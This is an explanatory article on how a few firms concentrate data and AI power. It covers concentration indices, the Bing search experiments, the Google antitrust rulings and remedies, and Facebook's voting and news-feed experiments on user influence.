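# Concentration of data and AI power in a few firms, compared with the risk from any single company

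## What is being compared: one company, a few companies, data and models

Few-firm concentration in artificial intelligence (AI) means that a handful of companies hold most of the user data, computing power or leading models, whoever runs those companies. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta reached that position through search, software, retail and social networks. OpenAI and Anthropic, which train some of the most capable AI models, joined them in the 2020s. Most of these companies buy chips from one designer, Nvidia. Public worry tends to focus on single-company risk, such as the risk from one firm's chief executive or privacy practices. Single-company risk depends on the conduct, leaders or failures of one firm, and would fall if someone reformed that firm or shut it down.

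People easily confuse the risk from a single company with the risk from concentration. One test is whether the danger would remain if a regulator reformed or closed the company. If it would mostly disappear, it was a single-company risk. If another firm would take the company's place, with the same customers and incentives, the danger came from concentration.

The reasoning behind the test comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), who objected in *Thinking About Risks From AI* to sorting AI risks into misuse and accidents. Both labels direct attention to the last step before a harm, either the person who abused the system or the engineer who built it badly. They argued that in many situations, changing one agent's behaviour would barely change the level of risk. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

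Their own example shows that the test rarely gives a clean answer. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone. The car had detected the victim early enough to stop, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, and an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. A better-run Uber would probably have avoided that crash, but every other firm building such cars would still have faced the market pressure. For most real cases, the useful question is how much of the danger would remain if the one company were better run.

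### Lock-in, accountability and misuse

Critics of concentration argue that it locks users and societies in, weakens accountability, and makes misuse easier.

Lock-in is a situation that has become too hard for users, rivals or governments to leave or reverse. For example, a small company with ten years of documents in one provider's software may be free to leave but stay because it would have to move the files, rebuild the security settings and retrain the staff. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, describes customers of cloud providers in a similar position. Writers on long-term risk also use the term on a far larger scale. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, use "value lock-in" to mean that today's moral and political views become fixed before humanity has had time to revise them. Both uses describe something that is hard to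 leave, but a company getting stuck with its software is no evidence that a civilisation will get stuck with its values.

Accountability means that someone outside a firm's leadership can learn what the firm does, demand reasons and impose consequences. For example, a job applicant rejected by hiring software might ask the employer why. But the employer may have bought the software and be unable to see inside it, and the seller may rent the underlying model from a third company. The applicant could then struggle to get an explanation even if nobody is hiding anything. Marciniak points out that contesting a decision becomes harder when different contractors hold the data, documentation and expertise.

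Misuse is the use of data or AI against the interests of the people affected, whether by those who control it or by those who gain access to it. Examples include an employee of a social network who reads a former partner's private messages, and an outside fraudster who clones a voice from online videos and phones the speaker's parents for money. Grey and Segerie define misuse more narrowly, as the intentional use of AI to cause harm, and include corporations and states among those who might do this. They classify the concentration of power separately, as a systemic risk, which no single actor intended. The claim that concentration makes misuse easier therefore links a condition that perhaps nobody chose to a deliberate act that somebody might later commit. Evidence that power is concentrated doesn't by itself show that misuse is likely.

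### Two kinds of firm and the layers they draw on

A data platform is a firm whose power comes from having many users and records of what they do, such as a search engine or a social network. The usual explanation for its lasting power is a data feedback loop, in which more users produce more data, which improves the product, which attracts more users. A frontier developer is a firm that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. It can start with hardly any users, but it needs a great deal of money, because almost no one can afford the computing power for a leading model. Google is both a data platform and a frontier developer.

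OpenAI's early history shows how the two kinds become linked. The newcomer beat the incumbents to the most popular AI product in the world, ChatGPT, and within weeks it depended on one of them, Microsoft. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) recounts that the chatbot passed 100 million users within about two months of its release in November 2022. Answering them took expensive computing time, and OpenAI had almost no revenue. In January 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion in cash and cloud credits. In return it became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and took 75 percent of the startup's profits until it had earned back its investment.

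What it depended on was a layer. AI products rest on a stack of inputs, and for present purposes five matter:

- chips, which perform the calculations;
- cloud computing, meaning data centres full of chips that other firms can rent;
- data, from the open internet, from hired annotators or from a firm's own users;
- models, the trained systems themselves;
- distribution, the app stores, phones and office software through which products reach people.

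Corrigan identifies computing, data, access to models and distribution as chokepoints, where a firm that controls an input can hold back its rivals. Google operates in every layer and designs some of its own chips, so other firms have little leverage over it. In May 2025, Corrigan described Anthropic as training models and building applications but relying largely on other companies for computing and distribution. Two companies may therefore compete as equals in the model layer while one is much weaker in every other layer.

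The ties among these firms have since multiplied. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of about 9,700 organisations and other actors, based on relationships that software extracted from more than 13,000 public documents dated November 2022 to October 2026. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have the most connections. Many firms hold several roles, so one company can be another's supplier, investor and competitor. The ranking deserves some caution because the search started from 36 model providers and did not cover private deals.

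### The Herfindahl–Hirschman index

Economists and competition authorities commonly measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI). To compute it, take each firm's market share in percent, square it, and add up the squares. For four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

Ten firms with 10 percent each give an HHI of 10 × 10² = 1,000, while a monopoly gives the maximum, 100² = 10,000. Squaring makes large firms count for more than their market share. The leader in the four-firm market has 40 percent of sales but contributes more than half of the index. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is about 3.3 for the four-firm market.

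Closing a dangerous firm removes whatever was wrong with that company, but it can also make the market more concentrated. Suppose a regulator closes the firm with 40 percent of the market, and its customers spread over the other three in proportion to their size. The new shares are 50, 33.3 and 16.7 percent, and the HHI rises from 3,000 to about 3,900. Reforming the firm instead would have left the HHI at 3,000.

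United States agencies treat a market as highly concentrated when its HHI exceeds 1,800, a threshold that the 2023 merger guidelines lowered from 2,500 in the 2010 version. The 2023 guidelines stayed in force after the change of administration. According to the law-firm note *FTC and DOJ Affirm Commitment to Biden Era Merger Guidelines*, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rejected calls to rewrite them or return to the 2010 version, and the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division agreed. Brown (2026), in *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals*, reported in January that the FTC was applying them to mergers involving AI.

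### What a market-share index leaves out

By this yardstick the market for AI models looks fairly healthy. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, computed or collected the index for one layer after another. A selection:

| Layer | Market | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | use of leading models through OpenRouter | 19% | about 1,150 |
| Cloud | rented computing infrastructure | 63% (three firms together) | 1,410 |
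| Chips | high-bandwidth memory | about 57% | 4,174 |
| Chips | advanced packaging, which joins logic and memory | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Chips | machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |

Models and cloud both fall below the 1,800 threshold, while the chip layers beneath them are far above it. Akimitsu gives no full index for AI accelerators, the chips that do most of the computation in training, but estimates one firm's share at about 86 percent. That share alone adds 86², or almost 7,400 points, to the index.

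So the index for one layer can be badly misleading about the position of the firms in it. If the four firms that scored 3,000 all buy their chips from a single supplier, the chip layer scores 10,000, and a customer who switches from one of the four to another still depends on that supplier. Marciniak makes the same point about AI products that look different but run on the same cloud.

The model figure is less reliable than the others because it comes from OpenRouter, a service through which software developers send requests to many companies' models. Akimitsu calls the result a snapshot from one platform. It leaves out everyone who opens ChatGPT directly or uses the assistant built into their phone. OpenRouter's users can presumably switch models most easily, so 1,150 probably understates concentration among ordinary users. The table also has no row for user data or for distribution, the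 two layers on which the platforms' power mostly rests. Data is hard to score this way because firms mostly keep it rather than sell it, which leaves little basis for calculating market shares.

Akimitsu reviews economists' own reasons for caution about concentration scores. A high score can mean that an efficient firm has won customers fairly. The score also depends on where the market's boundaries are drawn. One study in the review found that concentration in the United States rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 but fell locally. For AI developers, national boundaries may be the ones that matter. The production of leading models scored around 490 in 2025 when counted by firm, but over 5,500 when counted by country in partial data for 2026. The country score is higher because nearly all the developers are American or Chinese.

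Nor does the index tell anyone how a concentrated supplier could hurt its customers. Akimitsu uses a standard result here: the smaller an input's share of a product's cost, the less a rise in its price adds to that cost. If the input makes up 20 percent of the cost, a price rise of 1 percent makes the product 0.2 percent dearer to produce. In symbols,

∂ln *C* / ∂ln *p* = θ,

where *C* is the product's unit cost, *p* the input's price and θ the input's share of cost. Gallium, a metal that comes almost entirely from China, makes up a negligible part of the cost of a chip. Its price could double and chip buyers would barely notice. If the supplier refuses to sell, however, there is no chip. The danger lies in denial of access, and a price-minded regulator could easily overlook it.

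Market shares are an even worse measure of political and military power. A model market with an HHI of 1,150 would have the same score whether its firms sold help with homework or help with choosing military targets. Akimitsu cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argued that a firm with market power can afford political influence and has good reason to seek it, and that each kind of power then reinforces the other. When Cen and colleagues ranked organisations by who supplies whom, chip and infrastructure companies ranked highest, while the US military and federal agencies ranked near the bottom because they are buyers who depend on the others.

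### When private power becomes a problem

Size is not wrong in itself, and it has advantages. Large firms can pay for projects that small ones cannot attempt, absorb failures and keep a service running for millions of people. Corrigan, who argues for more competition, accepts that big companies spend more on research and that America's lead in AI would shrink if they declined. Too much competition can also discourage invention, since rivals copy a new product before it has paid for itself. Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, is the textbook example of what a monopoly can afford. Its inventions led to the semiconductor, the laser and the solar cell.

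Bell Labs is also an example for the other side. AT&T held back the answering machine, the speakerphone and fibre-optic cable because it feared they would damage its existing business, and many of the laboratory's discoveries became usable products only after a 1956 antitrust settlement opened more than 7,800 patents to other companies. Dependence on one supplier is also dangerous. In July 2024 a failure at the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers in airports, hospitals and government agencies. The failure was CrowdStrike's fault, and better procedures might have prevented it. But it was widespread because so many institutions relied on the same product, and they would have been just as exposed to a mistake by any other firm in that position.

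Marciniak offers a way to tell tolerable size from the troubling sort. Concentration, on this view, is "not in itself a violation of human rights", and the risk to people's rights is greatest when four conditions hold together:

1. the service matters for taking part in economic or social life;
2. the provider is hard to replace;
3. the provider makes its decisions out of sight;
4. the people affected have no effective way to get a decision reviewed.

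Suppose a freelance translator finds all her clients through one online marketplace. The marketplace suspends her account without giving a reason and answers her appeal with a form letter, and she cannot take her years of customer ratings to another site. Her case meets all four conditions. If someone with authority had reviewed it within a week, she would still depend on the company, but its mistakes would do her much less harm.

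The second condition amounts to lock-in, and the third and fourth are failures of accountability. Market share is not one of the conditions, so a firm with 15 percent of a market can meet all four for customers who cannot leave it, while a firm with 60 percent may meet none. Several firms can also meet them together if they offer the same terms and are equally unresponsive, and then the translator gains little from having a choice. Marciniak derives the conditions from a review of European law and case studies, and does not measure how often they occur together. The conditions fit people who use a service or live under its decisions. They fit less well when the person harmed has no dealings with the provider, as when a government uses a company's model against people in another country.

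## 2000s to 2026: Does user data keep rivals out?

The HHI is little help with user data, so economists and courts have looked for the effect of that data on competition in web search. If data keeps rivals out of any market, it should do so in search, where one data platform has led for about two decades. Google handled 80 percent of US searches in 2009 and nearly 90 percent by 2020, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), which summarises a trial court's findings. Microsoft's Bing came second with about 6 percent.

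### The data feedback loop

Each search leaves a record of what the user typed, which result they clicked and whether they came straight back. Suppose a thousand people search for "jaguar speed", and most skip a page about the car and click on one about the animal. The search engine can move the animal page to the top, so the next person finds it sooner. Better results draw more users, who leave more records. A rival with a tenth of the searches learns more slowly and loses users to the leader, so the rival then has even less data to learn from.

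The US court that tried Google adopted a longer version of this loop, which Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* reproduces. It has five steps, and the last three run through money:

1. More user data lets a search engine improve its results.
2. Better results attract more users and earn more from each search.
3. More users attract more advertisers.
4. More advertisers bring in more revenue.
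5. The revenue pays for engineering and for distribution, such as payments to browser makers, which brings in more data.

The U.S. Department of Justice cites findings that Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and nineteen times as many on mobile devices. Google trained one of its ranking systems on thirteen months of user data, an amount Microsoft would have needed more than seventeen years to collect.

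Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued in 2015 that such gaps matter little because the returns to extra data diminish quickly. He was defending his employer, but the argument is reasonable. The ten-thousandth search for "jaguar speed" probably gives the engine very little useful data that the first thousand did not. But Allcott, Castillo and colleagues found from Bing's internal logs, in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026), that more than 38 percent of Bing searches are for queries that users enter fewer than 100 times in a year. For those queries, an engine may never reach the point where more data stops helping.

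### What a doubling of data adds

Allcott and colleagues used the same logs to estimate directly how search quality changes as searches accumulate. They sampled 43,991 search terms that were new to Bing and followed them for a year. They measured quality by the click-through rate, here the share of searches in which the user clicks the top result.

The researchers counted only the changes in clicks that came from a change in the top result, because a simple before-and-after comparison would also include changes in what searchers want. People who search for a news event on the first day may want to read about it, while those who search a month later may only want to check the date, and they click less whatever the engine shows them.

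The curve they found is close to logarithmic, which means that each doubling of data adds roughly the same amount. In symbols,

click-through rate ≈ *a* + *b* × log₂(*n*),

where *n* is the number of earlier searches for the query, *a* is the starting level and *b* is the gain from one doubling. They estimate that going from 1 search to 5,000 raises the click-through rate by 6.1 percentage points. Since 5,000 is about 12.3 doublings of 1, each doubling is worth about half a point.

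| Earlier searches for the query | Extra searches needed | Approximate gain |
|---|---|---|
| from 1 to 2 | 1 | 0.5 points |
| from 100 to 200 | 100 | 0.5 points |
| from 1,000 to 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.5 points |
| from 4,000 to 8,000 | 4,000 | 0.5 points |

(The fitted curve is slightly straighter than a pure logarithm, so the first doubling adds about 0.4 points and the last one in the table about 0.6.)

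This curve gives some support to both sides of the old argument. Varian was right that a search is worth far less to an engine that already has thousands like it. But the curve never goes flat, so a rival with less data stays behind. If the leader has eight times as much data, the rival is three doublings short, or about 1.5 points behind. If both then grow tenfold, the gap stays the same, unless it drives the rival's users away.

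Using their full model, Allcott and colleagues estimate that access to Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate from 23.5 to 24.8 percent. Whether a difference of 1.3 percentage points could hold back a competitor depends on how much users care about small differences in quality. The researchers ran an experiment partly to find this out.

### Paying people to try Bing

In spring 2024 the team recruited 2,354 American desktop users from Prolific, an online survey panel, and installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. Of these, 1,461 kept it for two months and met the other conditions for the final analysis. About 96 percent used Google. The researchers assigned the Google users at random to one of four groups:

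- a control group, which only received instructions about bookmarks;
- an "active choice" group, which had to say which search engine it wanted and got help setting it up;
- a "default change" group, which could earn $10 by switching to Bing for two days, with no reminder to switch back;
- a "switch bonus" group, which could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Bing for two weeks and then had to make an active choice.

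When Allcott and colleagues made Google users choose a search engine, only 1.2 percent switched to Bing. Nearly all the users wanted Google, or at least thought they did, which is evidence against the idea that people use it merely because it came with the browser.

When offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 58 percent of Google users switched. At the end they chose again with no money at stake, and 33 percent of the switchers stayed with Bing. People who accept such an offer may have liked Google less to begin with, so it is fairer to compare whole groups, including everyone who refused the money. In the last week of the experiment, Bing's share was 22 percent in the switch bonus group and 2.5 percent in the active choice group. Both groups had chosen freely, but most of the switch bonus group had first used Bing for two weeks. In a follow-up survey, 66 percent of those who stayed said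 Bing was better than they had expected.

In the default change group, some people stayed with Bing out of inertia. Of the group's members, 81 percent took the $10, and two months later those who had switched still made 46 percent of their searches on Bing. Some had come to prefer it, but 42 percent of those who kept using it said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much trouble. The researchers estimate that about a third of users never think about their search engine.

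The team also made Bing worse for some participants by having the extension silently reverse the order of the results on each page. Clicks on the top result fell by 15 points, more than ten times the 1.3 points that Google's data would add. Yet Bing's share among these users fell by only about 3.4 points, a drop too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size. The true effect could be as large as 9 points. Even so, a gain that users would barely notice seems unlikely to bring many of them to Bing.

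### Simulating the remedies

Allcott and colleagues used these results to simulate several policies for the US desktop market, treating Google and Bing as the only competitors. Consumer surplus here means the dollar value that users get from their search engine.

| Scenario | Google's share | Change in consumer surplus, per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 88.9% | none |
| Google shares its search data with Bing | 88.9% | +$0.01 |
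| Choice screen when a user installs Chrome | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
| Bing preset on every browser | 50.0% | −$73 |
| Bing preset for two weeks, then a choice screen | 74.2% | +$0.06 |
| No inattention, switching costs or wrong beliefs about quality | 75.7% | +$5.92 |

Removing every friction on the users' side would raise Bing's share from 11 to 24 percent. Sharing data would have almost no effect, even combined with the other changes. Choice screens, which Google introduced on Android phones after a 2018 European ruling, would also have little effect. Google lost less than 2 points from the European screens, according to the researchers' earlier summary of the study for ProMarket.

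Making Bing the default would transform the market, but many people would keep using a search engine they like less because they would never get round to changing it. Making it the default for two weeks would avoid most of that harm, because people would try Bing and then be asked which engine they want. This may be the cleverest idea in the paper, but it would be hard to carry out, since regulators would have to make every browser maker install a product that most buyers do not want at first.

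The study covers only desktop computers, and changing a default may be harder on a phone. Its participants were younger and better educated than American adults in general. Its estimate of the value of data relies on stronger assumptions than its other findings, and the researchers call it more speculative. The estimate is based on new queries and counts only improvements in the ranking of results. Three of the researchers used to work at Microsoft Research, and one has done litigation consulting for Google.

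### Evidence that data matters more

Other studies give data a larger role, although the raw estimates are closer than the debate suggests. Allcott and colleagues compare their Bing curve with two of these studies. The study by He and co-authors found a gain of about 2 points as a query went from 300 to 1,900 searches, while the Bing curve implies 1.5. Schaefer and Sapi found a gain of 3 to 5 points between 1 and 5,000 searches, less than the 6.1 points on Bing.

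Researchers disagree mostly about which data to count. *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities* (Lei, Chen and Sen, 2026) reviews this work. Schaefer and Sapi studied learning from a single user's history as well as across users, and Yoganarasimhan found significant returns to personal data when a search engine tailors its results. A rival can't easily copy this knowledge because it has no history with the user. Klein and co-authors concluded that large firms need to share user data for competing engines to improve. However, Chiou and Tucker found no change in clicks when Yahoo and Microsoft cut the time they kept individual records to 90 days.

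Lei and colleagues also ran a far larger experiment of their own at a Chinese technology company with about 100 million monthly users. The company's app suggested searches as users typed, drawing partly on an autocomplete service it bought from the market leader. For 108 days, the researchers cut off that service for a random share of 2.3 million users. Clicks on the suggestions fell by 4.6 percent on average. The loss was 8 to 9 percent in the first three weeks but about 4 percent by the end.

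The likely reason is that the company's own data improved once it stopped relying on the leader's. The leader's data was valuable, but the company could replace about half of that value within four months. Access to the leader's data had also slowed the company's learning. A start-up without 100 million users would presumably recover more slowly, if at all.

### The case against Google

The US government and a group of states sued Google in 2020. On 5 August 2024, a federal court in Washington ruled that Google had unlawfully monopolised general search and the text ads beside search results. The court found that Google did this through exclusive contracts with browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers (Congressional Research Service, *District Court Holds That Google Unlawfully Monopolizes Online Search*, 2024).

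Google used the contracts to make its search engine the default. Starting in 2005, it paid Apple to be the only preset search engine in the Safari browser, and it refused when Apple asked for more freedom in 2009 and 2012. Android phone makers that wanted Google's app store had to put its search bar on the home screen. The U.S. Department of Justice notes that Google's payments for defaults had reached $26.3 billion a year by 2021, almost four times all of its other search costs. About half of all US queries went through the defaults Google paid for.

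The court also found that the contracts deprived rivals of data, which it called "the essential raw material" of a search engine. This finding seems to contradict the Bing estimates because the court was answering a different question. It had to decide whether the contracts contributed significantly to Google's monopoly, and it declined to calculate how much of Google's scale came from them. It also counted uses of data that the Bing study leaves out, such as deciding which pages to index, interpreting misspelt words, testing new features and selling advertisements.

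The feedback loop could keep rivals out through revenue alone, even if Google learned nothing from its users. More searches bring more advertising revenue, which Google spends on the next round of deals to be the default search engine, and those defaults bring more searches.

Neeva's history fits that account. A former Google executive founded this subscription search engine, raised enough capital, and built an index thatallowed it to answer 60 percent of queries itself. It closed within four years of launch, which the court attributed partly to its lack of efficient distribution. One company's failure is weak evidence, and Neeva also charged for something people could get for free. But it had built much of a working search engine without anything like Google's data.

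### What the judge ordered, and what he refused

The government wanted Google to sell Chrome, its browser, and to stop paying for defaults. Mehta (2025), in *United States v. Google LLC*, refused both. The judge did impose several lesser remedies:

- Google may no longer make exclusive distribution contracts for its search engine, browser or AI assistant, and partners must be free to change defaults every year.
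- It must give qualified competitors a one-time copy of some of its search index, along with certain data on how users interact with results.
- It must supply those competitors with search results and text advertisements for five years while they build their own systems.

The U.S. Department of Justice says that a competitor may use Google's results for at most 40 percent of its queries in the first year, and that this limit then falls. The limit should reduce the danger Lei and colleagues found, that a smaller firm will rely on the leader and fail to develop its own data.

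The package looks strange next to the simulations. The judge ordered data sharing, which would hardly change the market according to the Bing estimates, and left in place the payments for defaults, which matter most. His refusal to require choice screens is consistent with the evidence. The simulations also give some support to his caution about payments, since a sudden switch to Bing would leave many users worse off.

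"The emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case," Mehta wrote, referring to generative AI, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. No witness at the first trial had described chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines. By the remedies hearing in 2025, tens of millions of people were using them to look things up, and an Apple executive testified that Google searches in Safari had fallen for the first time in 22 years.

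AI was at most part of the reason Google avoided a breakup. The judge said he refused to order the sale of Chrome because Google had not used the browser to impose its illegal restraints, and because the link between its conduct and its monopoly was too weak to justify so drastic a step. AI mattered more to his decision on the payments. He thought they were easier to tolerate now that well-funded AI companies could bid for defaults too, and he feared that a ban would badly hurt the browser and phone makers who depend on the money.

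In an August 2026 brief reported by PPC Land, the technology policy specialists Joel Thayer and Asad Ramzanali argued that generative AI cannot keep Google's search monopoly in check because money from that monopoly paid for Google's AI. Their argument applies more strongly to Google's own products than to OpenAI, which estimated its share of the US chatbot market at about 85 percent in December 2024.

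### Advertising technology and the appeals

A second federal court, in Virginia, found that Google also held an illegal monopoly in advertising technology, the software websites use to sell ad space. In September 2026 the judge ordered Google to open up that business but rejected a breakup, as Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* reported. US agencies have now failed in all three attempts to break up a large technology company, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

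Two critics of the outcome disagree about its cause. Interviewed for *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?* (Hendrix, 2026), Barry Lynn of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, accused the judges of cowardice. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University put more of the blame on the government for not bringing in enough engineers to rebut Google's claim in court that separating its systems would be nearly impossible. If he is right, the failures are better evidence of how the government prepared its cases than of whether a breakup could work.

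Neither case is over. Google is appealing the advertising ruling. Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'* reported in October that publishers suing Google separately had asked a New York court not to delay their trial during the appeal.

In its appeal of the search ruling, Google argues that Apple and Mozilla "sensibly chose" the best product, according to a filing quoted in MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. The government has cross-appealed to seek a ban on payments but has dropped its demand that Google sell Chrome. Both sides asked the appeals court to hear the appeals as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

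Data sharing has been slow to start. The remedies took effect on 3 February 2026, but in May MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling* (2026) reported that Google had not yet been required to share any data, because nobody had settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or which companies qualified. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reported that the two sides were still arguing in the trial court in October over how far the order reaches.

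### Habit and defaults, more than data

For search, the evidence that habit and defaults lock users in is much stronger than the evidence that data does. Paying people to try Bing got far more of them to switch than better data plausibly could. The case for data is strongest for personal histories and the many uses of data besides ranking, where the Bing study is weakest, so it would be wrong to dismiss it. It may also be stronger for AI assistants that draw on a person's own mail and files.

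"Lock-in" is an imprecise term here, because Allcott and colleagues estimate that switching away from Google costs users less than a cent. The barrier is to rivals, who would have to outbid Google's payments of $26 billion a year to reach people who have never tried their product. Much of Google's lead also has nothing to do with lock-in. With every friction removed, the simulated market would still have an HHI of about 6,300, down from 8,000, because most people prefer Google.

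Much of this would still be true if another company were in Google's place. Mehta observed that Google's contracts exploited the pull of defaults and the feedback loop but did not create them, because both are features of the search market. Banning exclusive contracts addresses Google's own conduct. In the simulations, if Microsoft held the defaults instead, Bing would have half the market, including many people who would prefer Google.

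## 2010 to 2018: What platforms showed could be done with user data

A company that people rarely leave can also influence what they do. In the early 2010s Facebook, the largest social network, ran experiments that measured its influence on users' voting and emotions. Disclosures in 2013 and 2018 showed how governments and political consultants obtained data that the platforms held.

### A reminder to vote

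On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million adult users a reminder to vote at the top of their news feed. The reminder had a link for finding a polling place, a button marked "I Voted" and pictures of up to six friends who had already pressed it. About 611,000 other users saw the reminder without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no reminder. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, matched 6.3 million of these users to public voting records so they did not have to rely on users' own reports of whether they had voted.

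Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among users who saw the faces than among those who saw nothing. The reminder without faces made no measurable difference. Close friends of the people who saw the faces were also more likely to vote. The researchers estimate that the message added 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 through friends, a total of about 0.14 percent of the voting-age population.

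Facebook ran a similar experiment during the 2012 presidential election. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, found a raw turnout difference of 0.17 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. After adjusting for whether each person had voted in 2010, they estimated a difference of 0.24 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.44. They estimated a total of about 270,000 extra votes.

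The users took part unwittingly, as National Geographic's *A 61-million-person experiment on Facebook* noted, and they depended on the researchers to tell them about it afterwards. A reminder to vote is hardly misuse, but Facebook could have shown it only to likely supporters of one party. Neither study suggests that it did. Because each user sees only their own feed, the other party might not have noticed if it had.

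### A week of altered news feeds

For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from users to see whether those users' own posts would change. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes the experiment, which involved 689,003 people. Some saw fewer of their friends' posts containing positive words, and others saw fewer containing negative words. Each such post had a 10 to 90 percent chance, depending on the user, of being hidden each time the user viewed the feed. For the control groups, Facebook hid a similar proportion of posts at random.

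People who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand, and slightly more negative words. Hiding negative posts had a similarly small effect in the opposite direction. The researchers argued that even their smallest effect would amount to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook. A writer for The Society Pages, a sociology site, replied that statistically significant results are easy to find in such a huge sample, and that basic design choices, such as having no dislike button, shape the mood of the feed far more. Word counts also cannot show whether anyone felt worse.

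The public outcry began only days after the paper appeared but more than two years after the experiment, according to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*. Kramer, who worked at Facebook, said the team had wanted to test a common worry that friends' happy posts make people feel left out, The New York Times reported in *Facebook Tinkers With Users' Emotions in News Feed Experiment* (2014).

The researchers had treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. The journal's editor expressed concern about this but noted that federal rules on research consent did not bind Facebook, a private company (Verma, *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, 2014). Cornell University, where the other two researchers worked, had decided its own review rules did not apply because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes.

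Any private company could have used the same gap, so reforming Facebook alone would not have closed it. Concentration mattered because of the scale it allowed. An effect this small would have been undetectable and probably harmless on a site with ten thousand users.

### Performative power

Computer scientists later proposed performative power as a general measure of this kind of influence. It is how far a platform can change what people do by changing its own system. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) illustrates it with traffic forecasts. If a navigation app predicts a jam on one road, drivers may take another, so the forecast changes the traffic it was meant to predict.

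Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define the quantity as

P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

where the sum runs over every user *u* in the population *U*. *F* is the set of changes the platform could make, z(u) is what a user does now, and z_f(u) is what the same user would do after the change *f*. The function "dist" measures how far apart those two are, and E averages over chance. The formula takes the average over all users for each possible change, and "sup" picks out the largest of those averages.

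Suppose three people watch 10, 20 and 30 minutes of political video a day, and a new ranking would change this to 13, 20 and 24. Their viewing would change by 3, 0 and 6 minutes, or 3 minutes on average. If no other change available to the platform would change their viewing more on average, its performative power over their viewing is 3 minutes, which can be calculated without defining a market or measuring market share.

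Competition reduces this power in theory. Hardt and colleagues model platforms that people must adapt to, as video makers do when they change their videos to rank higher. If two platforms are perfect substitutes, neither has any performative power, because people go to whichever demands less of them. In another of their models, where people divide evenly among several firms, each firm's power shrinks as the number of firms grows. But firms that collude regain the power of a monopoly, so five firms with a fifth of the users each could together steer people as far as one firm with all the users.

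### Moving the first search result

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this power in web search. They gave 85 volunteers a browser extension that rearranged some results on Google and Bing before the page appeared. The extension chose an arrangement at random for each search and added a delay too short to notice. Over five months it recorded about 57,000 clicks, nearly all on Google.

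When the extension moved Google's first result down one place, people clicked it in 24 percent of searches, down from 43 percent. The researchers also compared pages with and without advertisements and shopping boxes, for the 3 percent of searches where Google normally shows those boxes.

| Change to the page | Clicks lost by the first ordinary result |
|---|---|
| Moved down one place | 44% |
| Moved down two places | more than half |
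| Shopping box added | 23% |
| Advertisements and shopping box added | 44% |
| Advertisements and shopping box added, and result moved down one place | 66% |

The volunteers were people the researchers knew or contacted, so the exact numbers may not hold for everyone. The effect on Bing looked even larger, but that estimate is based on only about 600 searches.

The experiment imitated conduct for which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017. Google had demoted rival price-comparison sites in its results while displaying its own service in prominent boxes. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues estimate how such conduct could affect a site that gets 80 percent of its visitors from Google, 70 percent of them when it ranks in the top two results. If the site lost an average of 53 percent of the visits from those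 two places, which is a cautious estimate, Google could redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30 percent, of its traffic.

People who dislike being steered may stay in practice, even though they leave in the model. When Allcott and colleagues reversed the order of Bing's results, they could not detect a clear loss of users.

### When a small effect is enough

Clicks are much easier to influence than votes. Trying the top result takes a searcher almost no effort, whereas the Facebook reminder had to get people to a polling place, and it changed turnout by less than half a percentage point. People also hear from many other sources. Jones and colleagues note that reminders usually have less effect in presidential elections, when campaigns spend more and fewer non-voters are left to persuade.

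*Platform-Induced Coordination* (2026), a theoretical paper, examines a platform that controls which users see each other's behaviour. It finds that the platform can raise participation by showing more of the people most inclined to act, such as keen protesters, and lower it by showing more of the least inclined, but only within upper and lower limits.

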